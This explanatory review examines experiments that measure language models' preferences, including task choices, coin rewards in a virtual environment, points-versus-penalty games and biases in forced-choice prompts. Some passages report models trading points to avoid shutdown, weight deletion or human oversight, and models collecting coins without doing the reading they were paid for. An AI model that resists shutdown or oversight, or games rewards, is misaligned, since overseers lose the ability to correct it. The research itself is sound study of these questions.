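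The card also reports that Anthropic repeated the test with other prompts, one of which asked the model only to choose a task, not to do it. Apart from a prompt that asked which task would be most helpful, the rankings from these prompts correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89, so having to do the task seems to make only a modest difference to Mythos Preview's ranking. The choice-only prompt was also worded more casually, so the test can't isolate the effect of having to do the task, but it suggests that the dispute over the word "revealed" may matter less in practice than in principle. The ranking by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking by preference, which is evidence that the model was not simply picking whatever would help a user most.

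Some of Anthropic's results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was in both experiments, had a negative score for ethical judgements among the Quora questions, yet its favourite tasks in Anthropic's test included high-stakes ethical dilemmas. This is probably because the tasks had little in common beyond the subject. One dilemma that Mythos Preview ranked highly came from an employee who had found that a drug company was under-reporting trial data to regulators, and who feared that exposing it would put hundreds of colleagues out of work. A casual Quora question about whether something is wrong has no such stakes. If this explanation is right, "ethics" is too broad a label to describe what the model likes or dislikes, and the same may be true of "real estate".

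In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the newer model Claude Mythos 5.2, Zvi Mowshowitz found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment.

### Do preferences for single tasks add up?

An independent researcher tested whether GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose doing nothing over doing two tasks, even if they preferred each task alone to doing nothing. The options were the five most and five least preferred tasks from the Claude Opus 4 system card, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models chose between single tasks in some trials and between sequences of two tasks in others. They never had to do any of the tasks, so these are stated preferences by Wang and colleagues' standard.

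The researcher set the score of doing nothing to zero. Each task then scored on the same side of zero for both models, whether they replied freely or in a fixed format that forced a choice, but the sizes of the scores differed considerably between formats. In free replies, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, such as designing a lethal virus and sabotaging nuclear plants. Forcing a choice in these cases produces a ranking of two tasks the model would not do at all.

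The score of a two-task sequence generally rose with the sum of its tasks' scores, but the relationship wasn't exact. For Haiku, doing nothing scored below many of the single tasks but above sequences of those tasks. If scores were additive, two tasks that each scored above doing nothing would also score above it as a sequence. Haiku may have an aversion to longer assignments, much as the more capable models chose shorter lists of conversions. Fatigue can't explain the result, because Haiku chose before doing any of the work.

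## Do models give up rewards for what they prefer?

An experimenter can measure how much a model would give up to do the task it prefers by attaching a penalty to that task, or a reward to the alternative, and raising it until the model switches. The scores in the previous section don't measure this. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment by Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, who gave electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells. It took an average of 17.7 volts to drive a crab out of a good shell and 15 volts out of a poor one.

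The difference between the two voltages suggests a trade-off. If crabs left every kind of shell at 15 volts, leaving could be a simple reflex. The test also requires a penalty that affects the subject. A shock clearly affects a crab, but it is much less clear that losing coins in a text game affects a language model.

### Four rooms and 200 coins

Tagliabue and Dung ran a trade-off test in their virtual environment of four rooms, after the guided tour that made each room equally familiar. For one room, they asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about and wrote 20 letters on its most common themes. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaned more towards AI and creativity. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The software shuffled the themes among the rooms in every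 session.

Each of the three models had 30 sessions, for a total of 90. In ten of them, the model explored freely. In another ten, once the model had read four letters, the software gave it 200 coins and began charging for entry to rooms. The favourite room cost 20 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the room of criticism 2. In the remaining ten, the model started with no coins and, after reading four letters, began to earn them by entering rooms. The favourite room paid 2 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the room of criticism 20.

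| Letters read per session (favourite room, criticism) | Free exploration | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6, 2.0 | 6.0, 4.4 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8, 2.3 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.7, 2.4 | 3.3, 2.8 | 2.3, 5.8 |

(The 4.4 for Opus 4 is the average of the ten sessions that Tagliabue and Dung list. Their printed average is 4.0.)

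Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference without coins, reading 54.7 percent of its letters in the favourite room. That share fell to 27.7 percent with fees and 24.9 percent with rewards. Opus 4's share fell from 42.0 percent to 36.4 percent with fees and 32.7 percent with rewards. Sonnet 3.7 began at 26.0 percent, about chance level, and fell to 19 percent with rewards. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that Opus 4 balanced costs and rewards in a way that reflects coherent preferences, and that the evidence for the two Sonnet models is mixed.

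The evidence for Opus 4 is weaker than its averages suggest. In the reward sessions, it read an average of only 0.3 more letters in the favourite room than in the room of criticism (standard error about 0.9). It read more in the favourite room in four sessions, more in the room of criticism in five, and the same number in both in one.

Oddly, Opus 4 read more letters when there were entry fees (16.6 per session) than when there weren't (10.7), and it read more on average even in the room that now cost 20 coins. Its budget of 200 coins hardly constrained it, since it spent at most 72 in any of the eight sessions with a recorded final balance. In one of them it finished with 198 coins, so it can have paid for only one entry, to the room of criticism, and must have read its four letters in the favourite room without paying.

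Tagliabue and Dung read a share of about 25 percent as a sign of strong preference, because people usually buy less of a good as its price rises, and a room costing ten times as much as another might be expected to attract almost no visits. But a price deters people because they could spend the money on something else, and the models could use these coins only to enter the rooms. After paying a single fee, a model could also read as many letters as it chose. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend, and that Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty.

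### The first room each model entered

A better measure is the room a model entered first. At that point it had seen the same preview of every room and had not read any letters in full. The software didn't mention coins until the model had read four letters, so the conditions were identical up to then and we can pool all 30 sessions for each model. Opus 4 started in the favourite room in 23 sessions, Sonnet 4 in 26 and Sonnet 3.7 in 16. A model with no preference among the themes would start there in seven or eight, even if it always entered Room 1 first, because the software shuffled the themes.

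If Sonnet 3.7 had no preference, the chance of 16 or more such starts would be less than one in a thousand, so it probably had one too. Tagliabue and Dung found no apparent favourite in its free exploration, where it read about the same number of letters in each room. Its later reading seems to have hidden the preference that its first choices showed.

### What the later letters measure

The share of letters read measures consumption, and it can depend on details unrelated to preference. In a trial version of the prompt, Tagliabue and Dung told Sonnet 3.7 how many of the 20 letters in a room it had read, and the model then finished every letter in a room before moving on. When they removed the count, the model usually stopped exploring after five to seven minutes and wrote that it had answered every letter, although most were still unread.

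The model's context also differs between sessions because it includes a log of the model's earlier actions. The software asked for a diary entry every 30 seconds, so a model that had praised the philosophical letters would have that praise in its context when it chose again. In the coin sessions, the totals appear to include the four letters read before the coins arrived. Sonnet 4 read only about ten letters in an average reward session, so about 40 percent of that total does not measure how it responded to rewards.

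The favourite room was also built from each model's stated likes. As with Wang and colleagues' leisure questions, those stated likes and the model's choice of room may both reflect a tendency to write about certain topics. Each model also had its own set of favourite letters, so differences between models may come from the letters. Swapping the letters written for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 would help separate the effect of the letters from differences between the models themselves.

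It isn't clear that the models disliked the room of criticism, either. Opus 4 wrote that the harshest letters had led to its "deepest self-awareness". Sonnet 4 sometimes chose the room of criticism when its favourite seemed out of reach, reasoning that the letters raised similar philosophical questions. If the two rooms are close substitutes for a model, it gives up little by moving from one to the other.

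A fixed-reward version, with the same recorded history in every session and a single choice at the end, would solve the problems of consumption and history. If every room paid the same, a model that treated coins as a score would have no reason to favour one, but a trade-off test needs unequal payments. The experimenter would vary the difference in payment from session to session and look for the point where the choice switches. This design would not show whether the favourite theme is more than a writing habit, or what a coin is worth to a model.

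### Were the coins rewards?

In the reward sessions, some models collected coins without reading. Sonnet 3.7 ended with 1,150 coins on average after ten minutes. No entry paid more than 20, so it entered rooms at least 57 times, yet it read fewer than six letters in the room of criticism. Sonnet 4 finished two sessions with around a thousand coins, sometimes by repeating the command to enter a room it was already in. These models could take the coins without reading anything, so they weren't giving up letters they liked for letters they disliked.

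Tagliabue and Dung accept that attaching fees and rewards to entry instead of reading may be a flaw, and offer two replies. The first is that animal researchers also make access the difficult part. For instance, they make an animal push through a weighted door to reach food, then measure how much it eats. Requiring effort for each mouthful would interfere with that measurement. This is a good defence of the fees, which resemble the first stage of a concurrent-chains procedure. It doesn't justify the rewards, because animal researchers wouldn't give an animal a separate reward each time it opened the door.

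They also reply that if coins were all that mattered, the models should all have collected them in the same way. But Sonnet 3.7 described its coin collecting as a success, while Opus 4 often wrote about a conflict between coins and meaning. In one session, Opus 4 stopped in the hallway and wrote that it had to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins". These differences show that coins weren't the only influence, though they could come from how the models write about themselves or how well they understood the rules, rather than from how much each model valued the letters.

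They also argue that the models were not just trying to please someone, since the letters appeared to come from different users with different interests and nothing indicated which room a user would want the model to choose. This is an advantage over games in which the prompt states a goal, because some models collected coins without being told to. Entries to the best-paid room became frequent, as they would if the coins were reinforcers. However, the software announced the payments in advance and kept the announcement in the context, so the models may have been following a rule instead of learning from the coins. An experimenter could separate these explanations by paying coins without announcing them in some sessions and announcing them without paying in others.

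### Points against pain

Keeling and colleagues used a simpler game. They told each model that it would receive 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on which number it picked, and that its goal was to maximise its points. They added that picking 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, or that picking 2 would bring pleasure. The intensity ran from 1 to 10 in some versions, and in others from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. Nine models, most of them from 2024, played each version 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine picked 3 every time.

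In at least one version of the game, four models switched from taking points to avoiding pain or gaining pleasure as the intensity rose. Cohere's Command R+ was the only one to switch for both pain and pleasure on both scales, but it went back to taking three points when the pain was "excruciating". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity but almost never gave up a point for pleasure. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, and one refusal mentioned addictive substances.

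Keeling and colleagues suggest that post-training explains much of this. Training a model to be harmless would make it avoid anything described as pain, and training it to be helpful would make it pursue the user's goal the rest of the time. They also suggest that models may represent how strongly pain and pleasure would motivate a person, and use this to imitate one without being motivated themselves. They leave this open and do not claim that any of the models can feel.

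Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined Gemma 2 9B's internal activity as it played. The model avoided the painful option almost completely, however mild the pain, but its activity still contained information about the pain's intensity. A linear formula based on that activity could account for up to 80 percent of the variation in the numerical pain level at the end of the prompt, although they fitted and tested the formula on the same prompts, which inflates that figure.

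They also pushed the model's activity along the direction that separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts. At one layer, their strongest pushes raised the chance of picking 2 over 3 from 78 percent to 90 percent when applied one way and lowered it to 42 percent when applied the other way. Smaller pushes had almost no effect. This is evidence that the direction has a modest influence on the choice, but it may carry the meaning of the words "pain" and "pleasure" as well as anything like a motive.

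### How to estimate a switch point

To find where a choice switches, Keeling and colleagues fitted a curve to the results,

P(3 points) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β0 + β1x))),

where x is the intensity, β0 sets the starting level and β1 is the slope. The switch point is the intensity at which the probability is one half. That happens when β0 + β1x is zero, so the switch point is −β0/β1.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used the same game and formula but replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that might matter to a model. In five versions, the penalty for picking 3 was less computing power, restricted capabilities, a period of shutdown, a period of human oversight, or a chance that someone would delete the model's weights. In a sixth, the reward for picking 2 was free time. They ran every intensity from 0 to 10 fifty times on each of eight models.

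A switch point means little without its slope. When the penalty was restricted capabilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slope of −0.72 and a switch point of 5.15, which makes β0 about 3.7. On this curve, its chance of taking three points is 98 percent at intensity 0, 53 percent at 5 and 3 percent at 10. If the slope were only −0.05, the switch point could still be 5.15, but the chance would fall only from 56 percent to 44 over the same range, and the model would be close to indifferent throughout.

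Switch points can also fall outside the scale. GPT-5's switch point for reduced computing power was 16.42, which is an extrapolation because GPT-5 almost always took the points. GPT-4o's switch point for shutdown was −5.56. According to its curve, it took the three points only about 10 percent of the time at intensity 0, which the prompt defined as no shutdown. The curve for free time also starts at about 10 percent, so GPT-4o usually gave up the three points even when the free time on offer was zero. It seems to have reacted to the words "shutdown" and "free time" more than to the amounts. Keeling and colleagues could not have detected this, because their control left out the pain or pleasure entirely.

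### How many of the trade-offs were coherent?

Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six outcomes, for a total of 48 combinations. They found a statistically significant effect of intensity in 23 of them, and a switch point within the scale in 15 of those. They then sorted all 48 by the size and shape of the change. One was "adaptive", with a large and smooth change, and four had a clear threshold. They count these five (10.4 percent) as meaningfully coherent. Another 17 were weak, and 26 (54.2 percent) showed no trade-off. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

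These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often models have coherent preferences. A model's preference counted as coherent only if the share of three-point choices never moved the wrong way from one intensity to the next. With 50 runs at each intensity, such reversals often happen by chance. Even if the curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its true choice probabilities, the results for intensities 0 and 1 would come out in the wrong order about one time in six, as would those for 9 and 10. GPT-4o's choices changed by up to 90 percentage points as capability restrictions increased, but this combination counted as weak because the change wasn't steady.

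The 54.2 percent is also hard to interpret. A model that takes three points at every intensity shows no trade-off, but it may consistently value the extra point more than anything else offered. A crab that never left its shell at the voltages tested would show the same pattern. Varying the number of points would help, since a model with a real trade-off should tolerate a larger penalty for a larger gain. Elwood and Appel did the equivalent by comparing good shells with poor ones. In both of the language model studies, avoiding the penalty always meant giving up one point.

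Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the one adaptive result, but the model may have been responding to the threat of either restricted capabilities or shutdown. The prompt for restricted capabilities, as Mikaelson and colleagues print it, defines 0 as "no shutdown time" and 10 as the longest shutdown imaginable.

The deletion game allows a further check because its intensities are probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the three points when the chance of deletion was 40 percent or less, and never when it was 50 percent or more. If the model were weighing one extra point against that chance, deletion would have to be as bad as losing between 2 and 2.5 points. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the point as soon as the chance reached 10 percent, so by the same calculation deletion would have to be as bad as losing at least 10 points. These figures probably don't measure how much either model values its own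 existence. Sonnet 4.5 may simply have followed a rule, such as avoiding any harm that has at least a 50 percent chance of happening.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid the penalties only because a restricted or deleted model earns fewer points later. They told the models that this was the final round, which should remove that reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and Sonnet 4.5 took the three points less often, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. They found partial support for the explanation in GPT-5, whose response to restricted capabilities was no longer significant. But its slope only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and they cut the runs at each intensity from 50 to 10. Even an unchanged slope would probably have missed significance with so few runs.

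### When the penalty is only a sentence

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not deliver what the prompts described. Nobody deleted a model or gave it free time, and the points had no effect because each game ended when the model wrote a digit. The model has to choose between an instruction to maximise points and a warning that begins with "However". A switch point may show how alarming the warning must be before the model sets the instruction aside. That is useful, but it does not necessarily show what it would take for the model to give up something it prefers.

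Some experimenters try to make points more meaningful by telling the model what they are for. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) has models gamble for tokens and tells them that the final total determines how much computing power the recipient gets, how strongly the recipient is steered towards helpful behaviour, or how many dollars a person receives. These stakes sound more serious, but they still exist only in the prompt.

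Promising a model money can affect what it says differently from what it does. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the promise raised a small Mistral model's rating of its own motivation from 81.0 to 85.0, but its performance score fell from 5.11 to 5.01. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) likewise found that offering models outcomes they ranked highly did not improve their work.

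The numbers attached to a reward can also be misleading. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same factor only changes the units, so it should not affect how anyone plays. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it did change how language models played, in different directions for different models. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models whether to accept between €0.10 and €1,000 for an inconvenience to the user. Some tended to reject amounts that were powers of ten. Their acceptance therefore didn't rise steadily with the amount, so a single point at which they switch from rejecting to accepting is meaningless.

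Instead of inventing a currency, an experimenter can use burdens that the software can impose, such as extra work. For example, a model could choose between immediately answering a question it likes less and converting a list of temperatures before answering one it likes more. The experimenter would make the model do the conversions whenever it chose them, lengthen the list from session to session, and record the number of conversions at which the model switched to the other question. To check that this number measures a trade-off, the experimenter could repeat the test with a less attractive question in place of the favourite, as Elwood and Appel compared shells, and see whether the model switches at a shorter list.

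## How much of the answer comes from the prompt?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model minds being shut down. She could ask it to choose between shutdown and another outcome, offer it points for accepting shutdown, or ask it to name a price. Each of these prompt formats, together with a rule for scoring the replies, is an instrument, and the three instruments might give different answers. Even within one instrument, she has to decide which option comes first and whether the model may decline to choose.

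### When swapping the options hides a bias

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask each question in both orders and average the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that this can make a model that ignores the options look evenly balanced between them. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas that set one value against another, such as candour against care. They had each model answer every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, and swapped the labels A and B in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so it picked each option exactly 20 times, as might a model that found the two options equally good.

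Won and colleagues call it position lock when a model favours the same letter under both labellings of a dilemma. They also gave each model a concentration score, which is 0 if the model splits its picks evenly on every dilemma and 1 if it always makes the same choice on each. DeepSeek V4 Flash was position-locked in all 18 dilemmas, so its score of 0.06 is not evidence that it was neutral between the options. Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 overall and was position-locked in 11. It scored 0.62 on the other seven, so it was fairly decided where it responded to the options.

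A repeated letter can also be a coincidence. With 20 runs per labelling, a model that picks at random has a 41.2 percent chance of favouring A and the same chance of favouring B. It therefore has a 34 percent chance (2 × 0.412²) of favouring the same letter under both labellings, which would happen in about six of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are too many to attribute to chance, but Claude Sonnet 5's nine could be a coincidence.

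The low scores depended on the software used to reach the model. Won and colleagues first ran Opus through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own instructions. When they sent the dilemmas to the model directly, its concentration score rose from 0.34 to 0.66, and it favoured the same letter in seven dilemmas instead of 11. With reasoning enabled, that number fell to four. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 once it could reason. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models that reason before answering are almost immune to position bias. An auditor could describe the same model as neutral or as opinionated, depending on the program used.

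With direct access, Opus also declined to give a letter in about 10 percent of runs. These refusals disappeared when the experimenters added generic instructions for an AI agent. Refusals can also produce a false lock. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of the 40 runs of one dilemma, and an early version of the scoring program counted a stray A or B in those replies as a choice.

### Is a lock a sign of indifference?

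Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue instead that a model which always picks A is using the letter to express indifference, because the prompt gives it no other way to do so. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked A in both orders. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* likewise found that position bias mainly affects choices between options of similar utility.

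However, an ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern. Suppose the bias adds 4 to the log-odds of answering A, and a preference for the car adds 1 to the log-odds of picking it. The model then picks the car 99 percent of the time when the car is A (log-odds of 5) and 5 percent of the time when it is B (log-odds of −3). Averaging the percentages gives 52, which looks like indifference, but averaging the log-odds gives 1, or a 73 percent chance of picking the car without the bias. A lock therefore shows only that any preference is weaker than the bias. Recovering a preference like this takes token scores or many runs, because the model would answer B only about once in 40 runs, 20 with each order.

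DeepSeek's firm choices after reasoning also suggest that a lock can hide a preference, although reasoning may create a preference that the model did not have when it answered immediately.

Locks can also distort comparisons between options. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models chose between texts by people and texts by language models. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions 63 percent of the time, so it seemed to undervalue its own writing by about 20 percentage points. But position decided 72 percent of those choices, compared with 26 percent when the descriptions came from other models. Among the pairs where Llama chose the same text in both orders, it picked its own 83 percent of the time, and the gap nearly disappeared.

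### Separating words from order

Swapping the order doesn't remove a model's bias toward particular words. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave the small model Gemma 4-e4b two conflicting notes. In one example, an official guideline recommends Agile and a more recent team update recommends Waterfall, both project management methods. Fitch measured the log-odds of answering "Waterfall" in four versions of the prompt.

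| Log-odds of answering "Waterfall" | Guideline first | Update first |
|---|---|---|
| Update recommends Waterfall | e1 | e2 |
| Guideline recommends Waterfall | e3 | e4 |

An experimenter who only swapped the order of the notes would have just e1 and e2. The update recommends Waterfall in both, so their average mixes the influence of the source with the model's preference for the word. With all four cells, Fitch could separate them by the same arithmetic as in the design for debugging and summarising. The influence of the source is (e1 + e2 − e3 − e4)/4. The influence of coming last is (e1 − e2 − e3 + e4)/4, because the second note recommends Waterfall in e1 and e4. The average of all four cells is the preference for the word.

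Fitch also used the one remaining combination, (e1 − e2 + e3 − e4)/4, as a check. It should be close to zero unless something has gone wrong with the design.

In the condition Fitch considers cleanest, the more recent source had an advantage of 1.05 and the first note an advantage of 0.27. The word preference and the check were both close to zero. In a pilot without the full set of swaps, word preferences alone produced an artificial swing of 1.58.

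The advantage of coming first also varied with the wording, from 0.17 to 0.88 across ten conditions. If nothing else favoured either answer, the first note's word would win 54 percent of the time at one extreme and 71 percent at the other. These figures come from 13 pairs of words and a single small model, but they suggest that an experimenter can't measure position bias with one prompt and subtract it from the results of another. Models can also favour an answer because of its letter, such as A. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that this bias is often stronger than position bias.

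### Letting a model decline to choose

A forced choice can make a model look more decided than it would with other answers available. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They first asked each model, for every pair of values, which should take priority. They then gave each model 3,000 dilemmas and ranked the values by how often the model chose the actions that served them. They call the ranking from the pairs "stated" and the ranking from the dilemmas "revealed", although neither kind of answer had any consequences for the model.

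In some runs the model had to choose one of two options, while in others it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. A rank correlation measures how closely the rankings match, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
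| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

This happens because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. On the questions about values, between 48 and 100 percent of a model's answers were neutral. When a model picks privacy over creativity only because it has to pick something, that choice adds noise to its ranking, so leaving out such comparisons can improve the match between the two rankings. On the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers almost every time. If 99 percent of a model's answers are neutral, only about 30 choices remain for ranking 16 values. The low correlations in the last row therefore aren't good evidence that models act against their stated values.

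The improvement in the second row may also be partly an artefact of the ranking method. Mahajan and colleagues ranked stated values by the share of decisive comparisons that each one won. If a model makes a clear choice only when truthfulness is compared with creativity, truthfulness gets a perfect score without being tested against a strong alternative. The Bradley–Terry method would correct for this because it accounts for the strength of the competing values.

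The relationship with capability also depended on which answers were allowed. Across the 16 models with a capability score, more capable models tended to have better-matched rankings when neutral answers were allowed for the values only (correlation 0.58). When every choice was forced, the correlation was −0.2 and not statistically significant.

Leaving out neutral answers also discards useful information. Suppose two models put truthfulness above privacy whenever they take a side, but one takes a side in 95 percent of its answers and the other in 5 percent. Both get the same ranking, although a user would notice a large difference between them. Reporting these percentages would preserve that difference.

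Replacing a choice with an open question can change the answer even more. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models about taxes in nine scenarios. Claude Haiku models gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year when asked for the most they would accept. In a yes-or-no vote, Haiku accepted $3,000 every time, even though the prompt gave it a lower income. Letting Haiku reason before it named a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly found that direct questions and scenarios about the same personality traits ranked the models in unrelated orders.

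### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choices nevertheless reveal stable values. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The outcomes never happened, so these are stated preferences. To turn the choices into utilities, they assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

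P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are one unit apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76 percent of the time. If both are 0.5, it does so 92 percent of the time. This is similar to the Bradley–Terry method, except that some outcomes can have more variable utilities than others. The formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and fewer than 1 percent of the largest models' triples formed a cycle.

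They then calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. For each good they fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N units. If two goods have the same a, then N units of the first equal one unit of the second when ln N = (b2 − b1)/a. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

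Because of the logarithm, exchange rates are sensitive to small changes in b. A gap in b of only 2.3 times a produces a rate of ten, and widening the gap by another 0.7 times a doubles the rate. A change in the prompt can therefore change the exchange rates a great deal without changing the ranking of outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt changed the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced the letters A and B, and put the questions after long records of programming work. The utilities from all these versions correlated strongly.

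### The same question inside a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave models a different reason for choosing, which none of those changes did, by making the choice part of a writing task. Five models chose between 50 outcomes of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues had used, while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. In a fifth condition, the models got only the question. In every condition, they could reason briefly before choosing.

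The overall order of the outcomes was stable across the five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

That figure depends on how Trhlik and colleagues defined an exchange rate. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by the other's. If the utilities are 2 and 0.5, the rate is 4. If the second falls to 0.25, the rate doubles to 8, although the ranking is the same. The rate can therefore change enormously when an outcome's utility is close to zero. Comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest also exaggerates the effect of random error. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55, and the monetary value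 of a human life varied across the five by a median factor of 1.89.

But random error is unlikely to explain everything. In a related experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37 percent of the tests comparing two contexts showed a significant difference. The figure was 10 percent when the experimenters reworded the prompt instead, and 5 percent when they changed the temperature. Chance alone would produce 5 percent at the usual threshold.

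A model writing a video blogger's script may be predicting what the blogger would choose, not expressing a preference of its own. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's guess about what the user expects. The bare question has the same problem. It led models to reason in a formal, hedged style like that of a school essay, and only the Reddit context produced rankings that differed more from the rest.

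A question can also suggest its own answer. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses a test question about whether a tourist in Thailand should choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. People who compare the two online are mostly animal advocates, so a model may give an advocate's answer just by continuing a pattern from its training data. DeepSeek's reasoning began with a statement that the user was probably looking for an ethical choice.

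The differences between contexts can matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. A test using only the bare question would not have shown this.

### Five instruments, the same outcomes

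Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues found very few. But the two studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so it is impossible to tell which difference led to the conflicting results. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument.

Hung chose 15 outcomes that might matter to a model's welfare, including shutdown, deletion of its weights, human oversight, criticism and repetitive work, and used five instruments to measure how eight models responded to each one.

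| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two outcomes, using Mazeika and colleagues' prompt | Utility |
| Numerical ramp | Takes or gives up points as a numbered intensity rises | Switch point |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the intensity in words | Switch point |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate |
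| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it will pick | Utility |

The two ramps are versions of the points games from Keeling and colleagues and from Mikaelson and colleagues. Hung repeated everything five times, giving 11,400 scored elicitations. Because the instruments have different units, Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to have the same average and spread. The analysis therefore concerns only how the models order the outcomes.

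Hung then used generalisability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. Suppose Kimi K3 ranks shutdown lower than the other models do. The difference comes from the model if it appears with every instrument, and from the combination of model and instrument if it appears only on the verbal ramp.

| Source of variation in the scores | Variance |
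|---|---|
| Order of outcomes shared by all models and instruments | 0.1883 |
| Differences between instruments, shared by all models | 0.3124 |
| Differences between models, shared by all instruments | 0.0279 |
| Differences between models that depend on the instrument | 0.1963 |
| Differences between repetitions, and other error | 0.3279 |

The third and fourth rows contain everything that distinguishes one model's ordering from another's. The fourth row accounts for 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6 percent, of their total, so only the other 12.4 percent would remain if the instrument changed.

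Some dependence on the instrument would appear even if all five measured the same preferences, because every score contains error and some contain more than others. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured one fixed set of preferences for each model. The share averaged 27.8 percent and was below 36.5 percent in 95 percent of the simulations. The highest share was 44.2 percent, about half of what Hung found in the real data.

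The same variances show how reliably the whole study measures the differences between models. Averaging over five instruments divides the variance in the fourth row by 5, and averaging over 25 scores (five instruments, five repetitions) divides the error by 25. The reliability is therefore

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.35.

A reliability of 1 would mean that a new set of instruments and repetitions gave the same differences between models. One instrument used once has a reliability of 0.05. Unlimited repetitions of that instrument would remove the error term but raise the reliability only to 0.12. Adding instruments helps much more. To reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, a study with five repetitions of each instrument would need about 38 instruments.

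### What the 87.6 percent measures

The 87.6 percent figure concerns differences between models, so it doesn't mean that 87.6 percent of a model's preference comes from the prompt. It can be high either because the instrument matters a lot or because the models differ very little. The five models in Hung's main analysis were fairly similar, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.95.

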